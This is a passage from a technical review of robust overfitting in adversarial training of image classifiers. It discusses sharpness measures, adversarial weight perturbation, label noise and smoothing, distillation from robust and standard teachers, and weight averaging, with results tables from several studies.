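The average-case and worst-case measures both give the rise in robust loss when the weights change, so a larger value means a sharper minimum. The attack makes new adversarial examples for every altered network, because examples made against the original weights would be too weak. For the average case, Stutz and colleagues drew ten random weight changes, each up to half the norm of each layer's weights ($\xi = 0.5$). For the worst case, they used PGD to search jointly for the most damaging changes to the weights and images, with $\xi$ at 0.005 or less.

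The limit on $\nu$ is relative to the size of each layer's weights because absolute changes are misleading. In a ResNet-18, a batch-normalisation layer after each convolutional layer brings the outputs back to a standard size. Multiplying the convolutional weights by a constant therefore has almost no effect on the predictions, but it changes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose largest eigenvalue is a common measure of sharpness. Doubling the weights of one network cut this eigenvalue from 1990 to 505, and halving them raised it to 7936, while robust error stayed at 62.8%. Both changes are close to the expected factor of four, since a fixed step is half as large relative to doubled weights and curvature depends on the square of the step. The worst-case measure stayed between 6.48 and 6.50, and the average-case measure ranged from 1.21 to 1.36, a variation that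 Stutz and colleagues attribute to random sampling.

### Flatness during robust overfitting

The baseline, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, was most robust at epoch 60, when the learning rate first dropped. Robust test loss then climbed from about 1.5 to 3.9, and the network became sharper by both measures. Whenever early stopping improved robustness, it also gave a flatter network.

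The same relationship held between networks. Across many training methods and settings, the average-case measure had a correlation of 0.85 with robust test loss. The worst-case measure had a correlation of only 0.54, partly because it is less stable. Retraining the same baseline changed it from 6.49 to 5.1. Flatness of the clean loss had an even weaker correlation, at 0.27.

The table shows four of the networks at the end of training. The errors come from AutoAttack, but the losses come from PGD because AutoAttack stops once the network misclassifies an input and doesn't raise the loss further.

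| Method | Training robust error (%) | Test robust error (%) | Test robust error, early stopping (%) | Robust test loss | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 10.7 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 3.91 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 43.1 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 1.31 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Label noise | 30.0 | 56.2 | 55.5 | 1.62 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
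| Label smoothing | 8.0 | 61.2 | 54.0 | 2.12 | 0.65 | 2.72 |

All three alternatives ended flatter than plain training, but label smoothing barely reduced the final robust error. With label smoothing, the error still rose by 7.2 points from the early-stopped network to the final one, compared with 8.2 for plain training.

### The bend at a robust loss of 2.3

Label smoothing nearly halved the robust loss but lowered robust error by only 1.6 points. Stutz and colleagues plotted robust error against robust loss for all their networks and found that a lower loss came with a lower error when the loss was below about 2.3, but above that, the loss could fall a long way with little change in the error.

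A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of $-\log(1/10) \approx 2.3$. If the loss on an image is higher than that, the correct class has a probability below 0.1, so some other class must have more than 0.1 and the prediction is wrong. Reducing the loss on such an image from 6 to 3 raises the probability of the correct class from 0.002 to 0.05, so the network still makes the same mistake, but with less certainty.

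Stutz and colleagues did not report confidence, but their figures put limits on it. At the end of plain training, PGD fooled the network on 61.0% of test images, and the mean loss was 3.91. The remaining images can each have a loss of at most 2.3, so the loss on the fooled images must have averaged at least 4.9, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.7% or less for the correct class. With label smoothing, PGD fooled the network on 59.4% of images and the mean loss was 2.12, so the loss on the fooled images averaged at most about 3.6, a typical probability of at least 2.8%. Label smoothing thus made the network's mistakes less extreme but prevented few of them.

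### Why label noise works better than label smoothing

Label noise replaces the labels of some training images with random classes, drawn again for each batch. At a rate of 0.3, with classes drawn from all ten, the true label keeps 73% of the probability on average, compared with 70% under the label smoothing in the table. Because the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to each logit is $p_k - q_k$, averaging over random labels gives the same gradient as training on the averaged label. The two methods therefore have almost the same gradient on average, and the main difference is that label noise makes individual updates vary.

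Yet label noise gave a robust test error of 56.2%, five percentage points lower than label smoothing. Stutz and colleagues suggest the extra randomness may be responsible. Label noise also kept the network from fitting its adversarial training examples as closely, with a training robust error of 30.0% compared with 8.0% for label smoothing. At a rate of 0.1, the two methods hardly differed, with test errors of 60.8% and 61.0%.

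The comparison shows that a softer target is not enough to prevent robust overfitting. It does not rule out confidence as a cause, because the two networks ended up with different confidence despite their similar targets. The mean PGD loss on training images was 0.91 with label noise and 0.47 with label smoothing. A mean cross-entropy of $L$ corresponds to a geometric-mean probability of $e^{-L}$ for the correct class, so these losses correspond to probabilities of 0.40 and 0.63. Plain training had a loss of 0.17, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84.

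Label noise also did no better than early stopping. Its final error was 56.2%, compared with 54.6% for plain training stopped early, so it prevented most of the decline in accuracy without raising peak accuracy.

### How adversarial weight perturbation works

AWP tries to produce a flat minimum directly. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, had watched the robust loss surface of a PreActResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-10. It was flat until the best checkpoint, at epoch 103, and then became steadily sharper as the gap between training and test robustness grew. They added a second maximisation to the usual objective:

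$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\nu}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_{\theta+\nu}(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big), \qquad \|\nu^{(l)}\|_2 \le \gamma\,\|\theta^{(l)}\|_2$$

The image perturbations $\delta_i$ differ from image to image, but a single weight perturbation $\nu$ has to raise the loss of the whole batch. One update has four steps:

1. Attack the batch with ten-step PGD, using the current weights $\theta$.
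2. Compute the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to the weights, and move each layer in the direction that raises the loss, up to a fraction $\gamma$ of the layer's size.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss again at the perturbed weights $\theta + \nu$, on the same training adversaries.
4. Remove $\nu$, and update the original weights with the gradient from step 3.

The network thus learns from the gradient at nearby weights where the loss is higher than at $\theta$. If the surface is sharp, the difference is large, and the update favours weights whose neighbours have lower loss. A typical $\gamma$ is 0.005, which limits the perturbation to half a percent of the norm of each layer's weights. Training takes about 8% longer, roughly as expected, because ten-step PGD and an ordinary update already require eleven gradient computations and AWP adds one.

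Wu and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with a PreActResNet-18. The table gives robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD.

| Dataset | Norm | Standard, best (%) | Standard, last (%) | Fall (points) | AWP, best (%) | AWP, last (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$ | 53.36 | 44.49 | 8.87 | 59.12 | 55.87 | 3.25 |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$ | 66.87 | 65.03 | 1.84 | 72.57 | 67.73 | 4.84 |
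| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 52.79 | 44.44 | 8.35 | 55.39 | 54.73 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 69.15 | 65.93 | 3.22 | 72.69 | 72.08 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$ | 27.22 | 20.82 | 6.40 | 30.71 | 30.28 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$ | 41.33 | 35.27 | 6.06 | 45.60 | 44.66 | 0.94 |

AWP almost eliminated the fall in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On SVHN, a fall of several points remained. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, the SVHN fall was larger with AWP than without it, although AWP made both checkpoints more robust. Unlike label noise and the remedies that Rice and colleagues tried on the original images alone, AWP also clearly raised the best checkpoint's robust accuracy.

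The gains persisted under AutoAttack. With a WideResNet-34-10, AWP raised the best accuracy of plain adversarial training from 52.60% to 54.04%, of TRADES from 53.08% to 56.17%, and of MART from 51.10% to 54.23%. The gain was only half a point, from 59.53% to 60.05%, for a method that already used extra unlabelled images.

### Does flatness cause the improvement?

AWP comes closer to a causal test than a correlation does, because it deliberately changes sharpness. Larger values of $\gamma$ gave flatter surfaces and smaller gaps between training and test robustness. But test robustness equals training robustness minus the gap, so a small gap helps only if training robustness is high. At $\gamma = 0.02$, the surface was flattest and the gap smallest, yet the network was less robust on both training and test images. Early stopping gave the flattest surface of the five methods that Wu and colleagues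 first compared, but not the highest test robustness.

Random weight perturbations had to be about 200 times as large as adversarial ones, and as large as the weights themselves, to flatten the loss surface to a similar degree. At that size, the network could no longer fit the training images well, and test robustness fell. Two networks with similarly flat loss surfaces can therefore differ greatly in robustness.

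This also weakens the theoretical case for AWP. Wu and colleagues justify it with a PAC-Bayes bound, a theorem that limits the error on new data of a network whose weights are randomly changed. The limit is the sum of the robust error on the training data, the rise in that error from the random changes, and a term that shrinks with more data. AWP controls the rise because the worst change is at least as harmful as the average one. But the bound is about random changes, which were of little use in training. It also counts errors, whereas AWP works on cross-entropy, which unlike the number of errors depends on the size of the logits.

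Stutz and colleagues' full results include more networks that break the pattern:

| Network | Test robust error (%) | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 62.8 | 1.22 | 6.49 |
| Constant learning rate of 0.05 | 62.9 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Entropy-SGD, three inner steps | 60.5 | 0.33 | 1.03 |
| Batch size of 8 | 58.2 | 1.55 | 12.27 |
| AWP with a tenth of the usual perturbation | 58.7 | 1.44 | 13.82 |

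With a constant learning rate, the network was much flatter than the baseline but no more robust. Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat minima, matched full-strength AWP on average-case sharpness and was flatter in the worst case, but its error was six points higher. Small batches and weak AWP each gave a sharper network than the baseline by both measures, with error more than four points lower. Stutz and colleagues conclude that a network needs at least some flatness, either average-case or worst-case, to be robust, but the small-batch and weak-AWP results are hard to reconcile even with that.

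AWP also makes the network fit its training data less closely. In their experiments it raised training robust error from 10.7% to 43.1% and mean PGD loss on training images from 0.17 to 0.99. By the same conversion as before, the typical probability of the correct class fell from 0.84 to 0.37. Zhang, Backes and Zhang likewise found that AWP lowers adversarial certainty. Because AWP produces flatness, a looser fit and lower confidence together, we can't tell from its success which of them prevents the decline.

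### How confidence changes measured sharpness

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that measured sharpness still depends on the size of the logits even when the limits on weight changes are relative. The last layer has no batch normalisation after it, so larger weights there produce larger logits and higher confidence. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, enlarging its logits drives both the cross-entropy loss and the measured sharpness towards zero.

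The effect can also go the other way. Confidence makes a network look flatter when weight changes leave its predictions alone, and sharper when they overturn them. Suppose a two-class example has a margin of 1, and a weight change is equally likely to raise or lower that margin by half. The average loss rises by 0.024. If all the logits are ten times as large and the change is still half the margin, the loss rises by only 0.003. If the change is instead twice the margin, it overturns the prediction half the time, and the average loss rises by 0.37 with the original logits and by 5.0 with the larger ones.

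Stutz and colleagues' average-case measure uses large weight changes and attacked test images, so predictions flipped by the weight changes probably affect it a great deal. Larger logits would then raise both measured sharpness and, through confident mistakes, robust test loss. Some of the 0.85 correlation between the two may therefore come from logit size. Consistent with this, the network with the constant learning rate had the same robust error as the baseline but half the robust loss (1.92 against 3.91) and about a third of the sharpness.

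One network that Stutz and colleagues took from RobustBench had an average-case sharpness of 0.08, far below that of every network in the tables above. It misclassified only 15% of clean test images, but its mean clean loss was 1.84, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.16 for the correct class. The network was flat at least partly because its predictions had such low confidence. Its error under AutoAttack was 45.8%, compared with 40.8% for another RobustBench network with a sharpness of 0.70.

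One remedy is to divide each image's logits by their standard deviation across classes before measuring sharpness. That standard deviation is the square root of the variance used to compute adversarial certainty, so the correction removes the quantity that Zhang, Backes and Zhang tracked. Stutz and colleagues did not apply this correction, so it is unclear how much of their correlation would remain with it.

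A formula from Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, makes the dependence explicit for the last layer. With weights $W$, features $\phi$ and class probabilities $p_k$, their measure of sharpness for one image is

$$\kappa = \|W\|^2\, \|\phi\|^2 \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

For ten classes, the sum is 0.9 when the probabilities are equal and about 0.02 when one class has a probability of 0.99. The sum does not depend on the label, so a confident mistake is as flat as a confident correct answer. Walter and colleagues found that attacks tend to move images out of sharp regions into large flat ones where the network is confidently wrong. They conclude that flatness protects a network only near the points where it is measured.

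Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a gap in even that local guarantee, giving a counterexample in which the loss rises more than 210 times as much as the guarantee allows. The guarantee omits the slopes of the loss for individual examples, which cancel out at a minimum of the average loss but can each still be steep. The measure is also arbitrary in another way, because adding the same vector to every class's last-layer weights can make $\kappa$ arbitrarily large without changing any predictions. Opazo's corrected version avoids this problem but keeps the factor that vanishes as the probabilities approach a one-hot label, so curvature is still linked to confidence.

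A model at a flat minimum can still have memorised wrong labels. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) describes solutions under logistic loss that fit noisy labels with unlimited confidence and are arbitrarily flat. With squared loss, however, every solution that fits noisy data perfectly must be sharp. In the study's experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size did not reach the flat overfitted solutions, especially with many training examples, so the existence of these solutions does not mean that training usually finds them.

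### Larger tests of sharpness as a predictor

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured sharpness in a much wider range of ordinarily trained networks, using measures that adjust to the size of each weight. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Among 50 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. Among versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings, the flatter networks did worse on other kinds of images, such as sketches.

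They also trained 200 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, a setup closer to the robust overfitting experiments. Sharpness tracked test error well among networks trained with the same data augmentation, but poorly across different augmentations. It tracked the learning rate more reliably than test error. That could explain why flatness predicts robust generalization so well within a single adversarial training run, where the learning rate drops just before the minima sharpen and robust test accuracy declines.

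*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) reports that regularisation often leads to sharper minima, and that these can coincide with better calibration and robustness. This happened even with sharpness-aware minimisation, the counterpart of AWP for ordinary training. *Position* (2025), a position paper on the fragility of measures such as sharpness, argues that a measure is weak evidence of a causal link if minor changes in training alter it much more than they alter performance.

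The most direct test for adversarial training comes from Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, most of them adversarially, and varied the architecture, training method, batch size, augmentation, extra data, early stopping and use of AWP. They ranked the networks by various measures on the training images and used Kendall's coefficient to compare each ranking with the gap between training and test robustness. For a sharpness measure, a positive coefficient would mean that sharper networks tended to have larger gaps.

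Stutz and colleagues' average-case measure had a coefficient of −0.36, so sharper networks tended to have smaller gaps. Two measures based on adversarial weight changes, computed on PGD examples, had coefficients of −0.22 and −0.25. A measure of how far the weights can move before accuracy changes did much better, at 0.59, but mainly because it separated robust networks from non-robust ones. Among networks with similar training loss, its coefficient was −0.19.

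These results do not directly contradict the correlation of 0.85, which was between robust test loss and sharpness measured on test images. Kim and colleagues also found that the average-case measure predicted robust accuracy better than it predicted the gap. One would expect their negative coefficients if confidence flattens the loss on training images. Networks that closely and confidently fit their adversarial training examples look flat on training images and also have the largest gaps.

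The mean loss on training adversaries predicted the gap far better than any of these sharpness measures. Its coefficient was −0.78, so networks with a lower loss tended to have a larger gap. This is partly true by definition, because a network with a low training loss usually has high training robustness, which widens the gap. Test robustness does not have this problem, and it was high for networks with a mean training loss between 0.5 and 1.0. These losses correspond to a typical correct-class probability of 0.37 to 0.61 on training adversaries, well below the 0.84 that Stutz and colleagues' baseline reached after robust overfitting.

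## Distillation and weight averaging

In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried two ways to limit the confidence that one-hot labels encourage. Knowledge distillation replaces part of each one-hot label with the output probabilities of teacher networks. Weight averaging leaves the labels unchanged and sets the final network's weights to the mean of the weights from many training steps.

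Distillation and weight averaging were proposed based on a guess about the cause of robust overfitting. *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (2022) summarises the guess as that the network fits the adversarial examples from early in training too closely and then adapts poorly to later ones. This explanation doesn't agree well with Yu and colleagues' finding that most of the overfitting came from examples whose loss became small only late in training. The two remedies could still work for other reasons.

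### A soft target from two teachers

AI-SCHOLAR's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression* describes the distillation loss as a weighted sum of three terms. The first is the cross-entropy with the one-hot label. The second compares the student with a robust teacher that was adversarially trained, and the third compares it with a standard teacher trained on clean images.

A temperature $T$ softens each teacher's probabilities. If it divides only the teachers' logits, the three terms add up to a single cross-entropy against one averaged target:

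$$q = (1-\lambda_r-\lambda_s)\,e_y + \lambda_r\, t^{\,r} + \lambda_s\, t^{\,s}, \qquad t_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $e_y$ is the one-hot label, $t^{\,r}$ and $t^{\,s}$ are the softened outputs of the robust and standard teachers on the attacked image, and $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_s$ are the mixing weights.

Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. For one attacked image, the robust teacher's logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the standard teacher's are 8, 2 and 0. With a temperature of 2, the target works out as follows:

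| Part of the target | Weight | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot label | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust teacher | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Standard teacher | 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Averaged target | | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Suppose the student already gives the first class a probability of 0.90. Under the one-hot label, the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's logit is 0.90 − 1 = −0.10, so the next update raises the logit further. Under the averaged target, the derivative is 0.90 − 0.79 = +0.11, so the update lowers it.

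Label smoothing also caps the optimal confidence, but at the same level for every image, whereas distillation lowers the cap where the teacher is less confident. With the robust teacher alone at half the weight, the image above gets a target of 0.75 for the correct class, while an easier image with teacher logits of 6, 1 and 0 gets 0.94. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that softer labels help on hard images and hurt on easy ones. Distillation also gives the rest of the probability to the classes that the teacher rates as plausible, as it should under Wei and colleagues' account of shared features. So if distillation works, lower confidence is only one of several possible reasons.

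Including a standard teacher in a remedy for overconfidence is odd, because in the example it raises the target for the correct class from 0.75 to 0.79. Lee and Chung found the worst robust overfitting with teachers that stayed confident on the student's adversarial examples. However, their teachers were robust networks and supplied the soft labels without a second, less confident teacher. A standard teacher probably contributes more to clean accuracy, which is much higher in standard networks than in robust ones.

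Both teachers must be trained before the student, and the training command on Chen and colleagues' code page takes two saved networks as inputs. A ten-step PGD update requires eleven gradient computations, and an ordinary update requires one. Training the robust teacher, the standard teacher and the student for equally long therefore takes about 23 gradient computations for every 11 in plain adversarial training, not counting the teachers' predictions.

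### Averaging the weights

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which Izmailov and colleagues introduced in 2018, developed from a method for combining several networks. AI-SCHOLAR explains that in this earlier method, the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls during the last fifth of training. The network's weights at each low point are saved to form an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. SWA averages the weights instead, so only one network has to run at test time.

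If $\bar\theta$ is the average of $n$ earlier sets of weights and $\theta$ is the newest set, the update is

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \frac{n\,\bar\theta + \theta}{n+1}$$

If a single weight took the values 0.8, 1.2 and 1.3 in turn, its running average would be 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1. Every set of weights counts equally, however old it is. Chen and colleagues started averaging at the first drop in the learning rate, which is when robust overfitting usually begins.

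Averaged weights normally don't affect training, which continues from the latest weights. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020) instead frequently replaces the network's weights with the averaged ones, so later attacks and updates start from the average.

Batch-normalisation layers need separate treatment when weights are averaged, because their stored means and variances were collected during training, with different weights. For example, if a unit computes a weighted sum of two independent inputs, each with variance 1, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give outputs with variance 1, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), gives outputs with variance 0.5. Dividing by the old standard deviation of 1 would leave these outputs at about 71% of their proper size, and such errors build up from layer to layer. The usual correction is to run the training images through the averaged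 network once, without updating its weights, and collect new means and variances. Some implementations instead average the stored statistics along with the weights, which takes less computation but is only approximate.

### Each remedy alone and both together

Chen and colleagues report that combining the two remedies raised clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 percentage points and robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points across five datasets, two norms and three training methods. The robust gains are much smaller than the usual drop from the best checkpoint to the last, so the baselines were probably early-stopped networks. The code page also describes the method as a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than early stopping.

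Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) reran the recipe in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* and tested it with AutoAttack. They trained PreActResNet-18s for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on SVHN. Following Chen and colleagues, they used a temperature of 2 and a mixing weight of 0.5 for the robust teacher, which had the same architecture as the student. In the combined recipe, the standard teacher had a weight of 0.2. "Fall" is the drop in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last.

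| Dataset | Method | Robust, best (%) | Robust, last (%) | Fall (points) | Clean, best (%) | Clean, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 47.35 | 41.42 | 5.93 | 82.67 | 84.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust teacher only | 48.76 | 46.33 | 2.43 | 82.89 | 85.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both teachers and SWA | 49.98 | 49.89 | 0.09 | 85.06 | 85.52 |
| SVHN | Standard | 47.83 | 39.77 | 8.06 | 90.18 | 91.11 |
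| SVHN | Both teachers and SWA | 47.88 | 46.46 | 1.42 | 91.59 | 91.76 |

On CIFAR-10, combining distillation with weight averaging almost eliminated the drop in robust accuracy late in training. Stopping standard adversarial training at its most robust checkpoint lowers clean accuracy by 2.24 points compared with training to the end. The combined method makes early stopping unnecessary, since its last checkpoint beat the early-stopped standard network by 2.54 points under attack and 2.85 points on clean images.

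The results on SVHN are weaker. The last checkpoint of the combined recipe was 1.37 points less robust than the best checkpoint of standard training, and the best checkpoints of the two were practically equal. For robustness alone, stopping standard training early would have worked as well on SVHN.

Distillation from the robust teacher alone removed about three fifths of the fall on CIFAR-10. Dong, Liu and Shang repeated this comparison with other datasets, networks and training methods, again evaluating with AutoAttack. Unless the first column lists a different setting, the runs use PGD training with a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

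| Setting | Standard, best (%) | Standard, last (%) | Distillation, best (%) | Distillation, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79 | 19.75 | 25.77 | 23.58 |
| TinyImageNet | 17.20 | 15.40 | 17.86 | 17.18 |
| VGG-19 | 42.21 | 39.12 | 43.59 | 42.69 |
| WRN-28-5 | 49.85 | 42.89 | 51.08 | 48.40 |
| WRN-34-10 | 52.29 | 46.04 | 53.11 | 50.97 |
| TRADES | 48.50 | 45.53 | 48.74 | 47.52 |
| FGSM | 41.96 | 35.39 | 42.82 | 41.61 |

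Distillation removed between 57% of the fall (on CIFAR-100) and 82% (with FGSM). It also improved the best checkpoint every time, but by no more than 1.4 points, so most of the benefit came at the end of training. In Dong, Xu and colleagues' experiments, plain label smoothing removed only about a fifth of the fall. The settings differ, but the contrast suggests that both the average softness of the targets and its distribution over images and classes matter.

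The rerun has no row for averaging alone, so the table doesn't separate the second teacher's contribution from that of SWA in the improvement from 46.33% to 49.89% at the last checkpoint. Stutz and colleagues tested averaging alone. At the end of training, the averaged network had a robust error of 60.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 62.8% for the baseline. With early stopping, the errors were 53.0% and 54.6%. Averaging helped at both points, but robust error still rose by 7.0 points from the early-stopped checkpoint to the end of training, compared with 8.2 without averaging. These errors come from only 1,000 test images, and sampling alone makes each uncertain by about 1.5 points, so the smaller gain, with early stopping, could be partly chance.

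### Checks against gradient masking

Networks trained on softer targets need extra care in testing. Softer targets change the gradients that attacks follow, and a network whose gradients don't help the attack can look robust when it isn't, a problem called gradient masking. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that label smoothing can defeat most gradient-based attacks without making the network robust. Attacks succeeded when they used larger steps, restarts and different starting points.

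Chen and colleagues checked for gradient masking with transfer attacks, which take adversarial examples made against one network and try them on another. These examples don't depend on the gradients of the network being tested. If they fooled it more often than a direct attack did, the direct attack must have missed effective perturbations. Chen and colleagues concluded that gradient masking did not explain the gains. Passing this test is fairly weak evidence, though, because adversarial examples often lose much of their effect on a network they were not made for.

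Dong, Liu and Shang ran more demanding tests. For distillation with the robust teacher alone, they added PGD with 1,000 steps, Square Attack by itself, and RayS, which uses only the predicted class. Distillation raised the last checkpoint's accuracy by 5.43 points under the 1,000-step PGD attack, 4.02 under Square Attack and 3.87 under RayS. Square Attack and RayS use no gradients, so gradient masking can explain at most a small part of the improvement.

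### Does averaging flatten the minimum?

The usual argument for weight averaging is that, late in training, the weights keep jumping around the low point of the loss without settling on it, because each update uses a small batch of images. Their average should lie closer to the low point. For example, if the loss along one direction is $50\,\theta^2$ and the weight alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, the loss is 0.5 at every step but zero at the average.

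In that example, the average has a lower loss but isn't at a flatter point, because the curvature of $50\,\theta^2$ is the same everywhere. Averaging can find a flatter point only if the curvature varies, for instance if the loss is steep on one side of the minimum and gentle on the other. Measurements are needed to tell whether the robust loss has this shape.

Weight averaging improved robustness somewhat in Stutz and colleagues' experiments, but their measurements provide little evidence that it flattened the minimum. At the end of training, the averaged network had an average-case sharpness of 1.28, slightly worse than the baseline's 1.21. Its worst-case sharpness was better, at 5.98 against 6.48, but retraining the baseline changed that figure by more than twice as much.

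Chen and colleagues' plots show a flatter loss with their method, according to AI-SCHOLAR. The code page describes this as flattening the input space, meaning that the loss changes less with the image, not with the weights. Li and Spratling had linked robust overfitting to growing curvature of that kind, so the plots are more relevant to their explanation than to the one about sharp minima. The plots also show the effect of the whole method, so the flattening could come from distillation rather than weight averaging.

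### How averaging could temper predictions

When networks' weights differ only slightly, averaging the weights produces logits close to the average of the networks' logits. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, one checkpoint gives an attacked test image a margin of 3 and another gives it a margin of −1. The first is right with confidence 0.95 and the second is wrong with confidence 0.73. Averaging their logits gives a margin of 1, so the prediction is correct with confidence 0.73. Its loss is 0.31, less than half the two checkpoints' mean loss of 0.68.

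If both checkpoints give a margin of 3, so does the average, and confidence stays at 0.95. Averaging should therefore lower confidence mainly on images where the checkpoints disagree. Late in training, the checkpoints probably agree on most training adversaries, because they have all fitted them, and disagree more often on attacked test images. This would make averaging more selective than a temperature, which softens every prediction.

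The evidence for this is thin. Apart from the loss plots, AI-SCHOLAR describes only one analysis by Chen and colleagues that bears on predictions. It uses t-SNE, which maps a network's internal features as points on a plane. The classes separated better with their distillation than with label smoothing, even for adversarial examples. But t-SNE mostly preserves which points are neighbours, so the maps can't show how confident the predictions were or whether the confidence was justified.

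In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, weight averaging appears to have changed little on the training images. The averaged network misclassified 10.0% of its attacked training images, compared with 10.7% for the baseline. If averaging made the network less confident, it did so without worsening the fit to the training set.

Weight averaging doesn't feed back into training, so the underlying network goes through the same updates and reaches the same confidence with or without it. Any robustness that the average regains must come from combining weights the network has already passed through. The network can therefore grow more confident on adversarial training examples while the average of its weights is more robust than its latest weights. Part of the late decline in robustness may be caused by weight changes that averaging cancels out.

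### Why a moving average can still overfit

Stutz and colleagues did not use the equal-weight formula. They followed Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training*, and kept an exponential moving average:

$$\bar\theta^{(t)} = \tau\,\bar\theta^{(t-1)} + (1-\tau)\,\theta^{(t)}$$

The decay rate $\tau$ determines how quickly old weights lose influence on the average. The tested values ranged from 0.98 to 0.9975. With 128 images per batch, an epoch on CIFAR-10 has 391 updates. The contribution of a set of weights halves every 34 updates at 0.98 and every 277 updates, or about 0.7 epochs, at 0.9975. Even at 0.9975, roughly the last seven epochs contribute 99.9% of the average.

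By the end of training, at epoch 150, the moving average contained almost nothing from around epoch 60, when the baseline was most robust. It was an average of overfitted networks, so it could cancel the noise between them but not the changes they all shared. This would explain why averaging helped by two or three points and left most of the decline in place.

In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of moving average and noted that its benefit depends on when it starts and how fast it decays. Dong, Liu and Shang tried Rebuffi and colleagues' setting, with a decay rate of 0.999, in the two-teacher recipe. They give no decay rate for their main run, which presumably used the equal-weight formula.

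| Averaging | Start (epoch) | Robust, best (%) | Robust, last (%) | Clean, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 80 | 49.98 | 49.89 | 85.52 |
| Decay rate 0.999 | 80 | 49.00 | 48.04 | 86.11 |
| Decay rate 0.999 | 0 | 49.01 | 48.01 | 86.20 |

The starting epoch made almost no difference with the moving average. This is expected for the last checkpoint, because at a rate of 0.999 the contribution of earlier weights halves about every 1.8 epochs, so almost nothing from epoch 80 is left by epoch 160. Changing the kind of average had a much larger effect, lowering robust accuracy at the last checkpoint by 1.85 points.

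An equal-weight average that starts at epoch 80 draws half its weights from epochs 80 to 120, when the network has had less time to overfit. Part of its advantage may therefore come from acting as a milder form of early stopping, since these less overfitted weights still count at the end of training. If so, its success depends on starting the average at the right time and not training for too long afterwards, because each further epoch adds another overfitted set of weights.

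The gap that distillation leaves can also be closed without averaging. When Dong, Liu and Shang chose the temperature and mixing weight automatically, distillation from the robust teacher alone reduced the fall on CIFAR-10 to 0.25 points.

### Later use of averaging and distillation

Researchers commonly combine weight averaging with checkpoint selection. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) used SWA to prevent robust overfitting, citing Chen and colleagues, and started it after 50 of 120 epochs, shortly before the first drop in the learning rate. The study still kept the checkpoint that performed best against PGD on the test images during training. Selecting it this way slightly inflates the result and makes it unclear whether SWA alone would have prevented a decline.

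*Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) replaces fixed averaging with adjustable factors on the steps that the weights take during training. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack did not fall between the best and last checkpoints for either a PreActResNet-18 or a WRN-34-10. The factors became very small after epoch 150 for the first network and epoch 100 for the second, so the weights almost stopped moving. The method is therefore similar to early stopping, and its success provides little evidence about confidence.

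The averaged weights can also serve as a teacher during training, as in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2024). Other work still distills from separate, pretrained teachers. Lee and Chung report that their weighting of training images gave higher AutoAttack accuracy than earlier distillation methods, including on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

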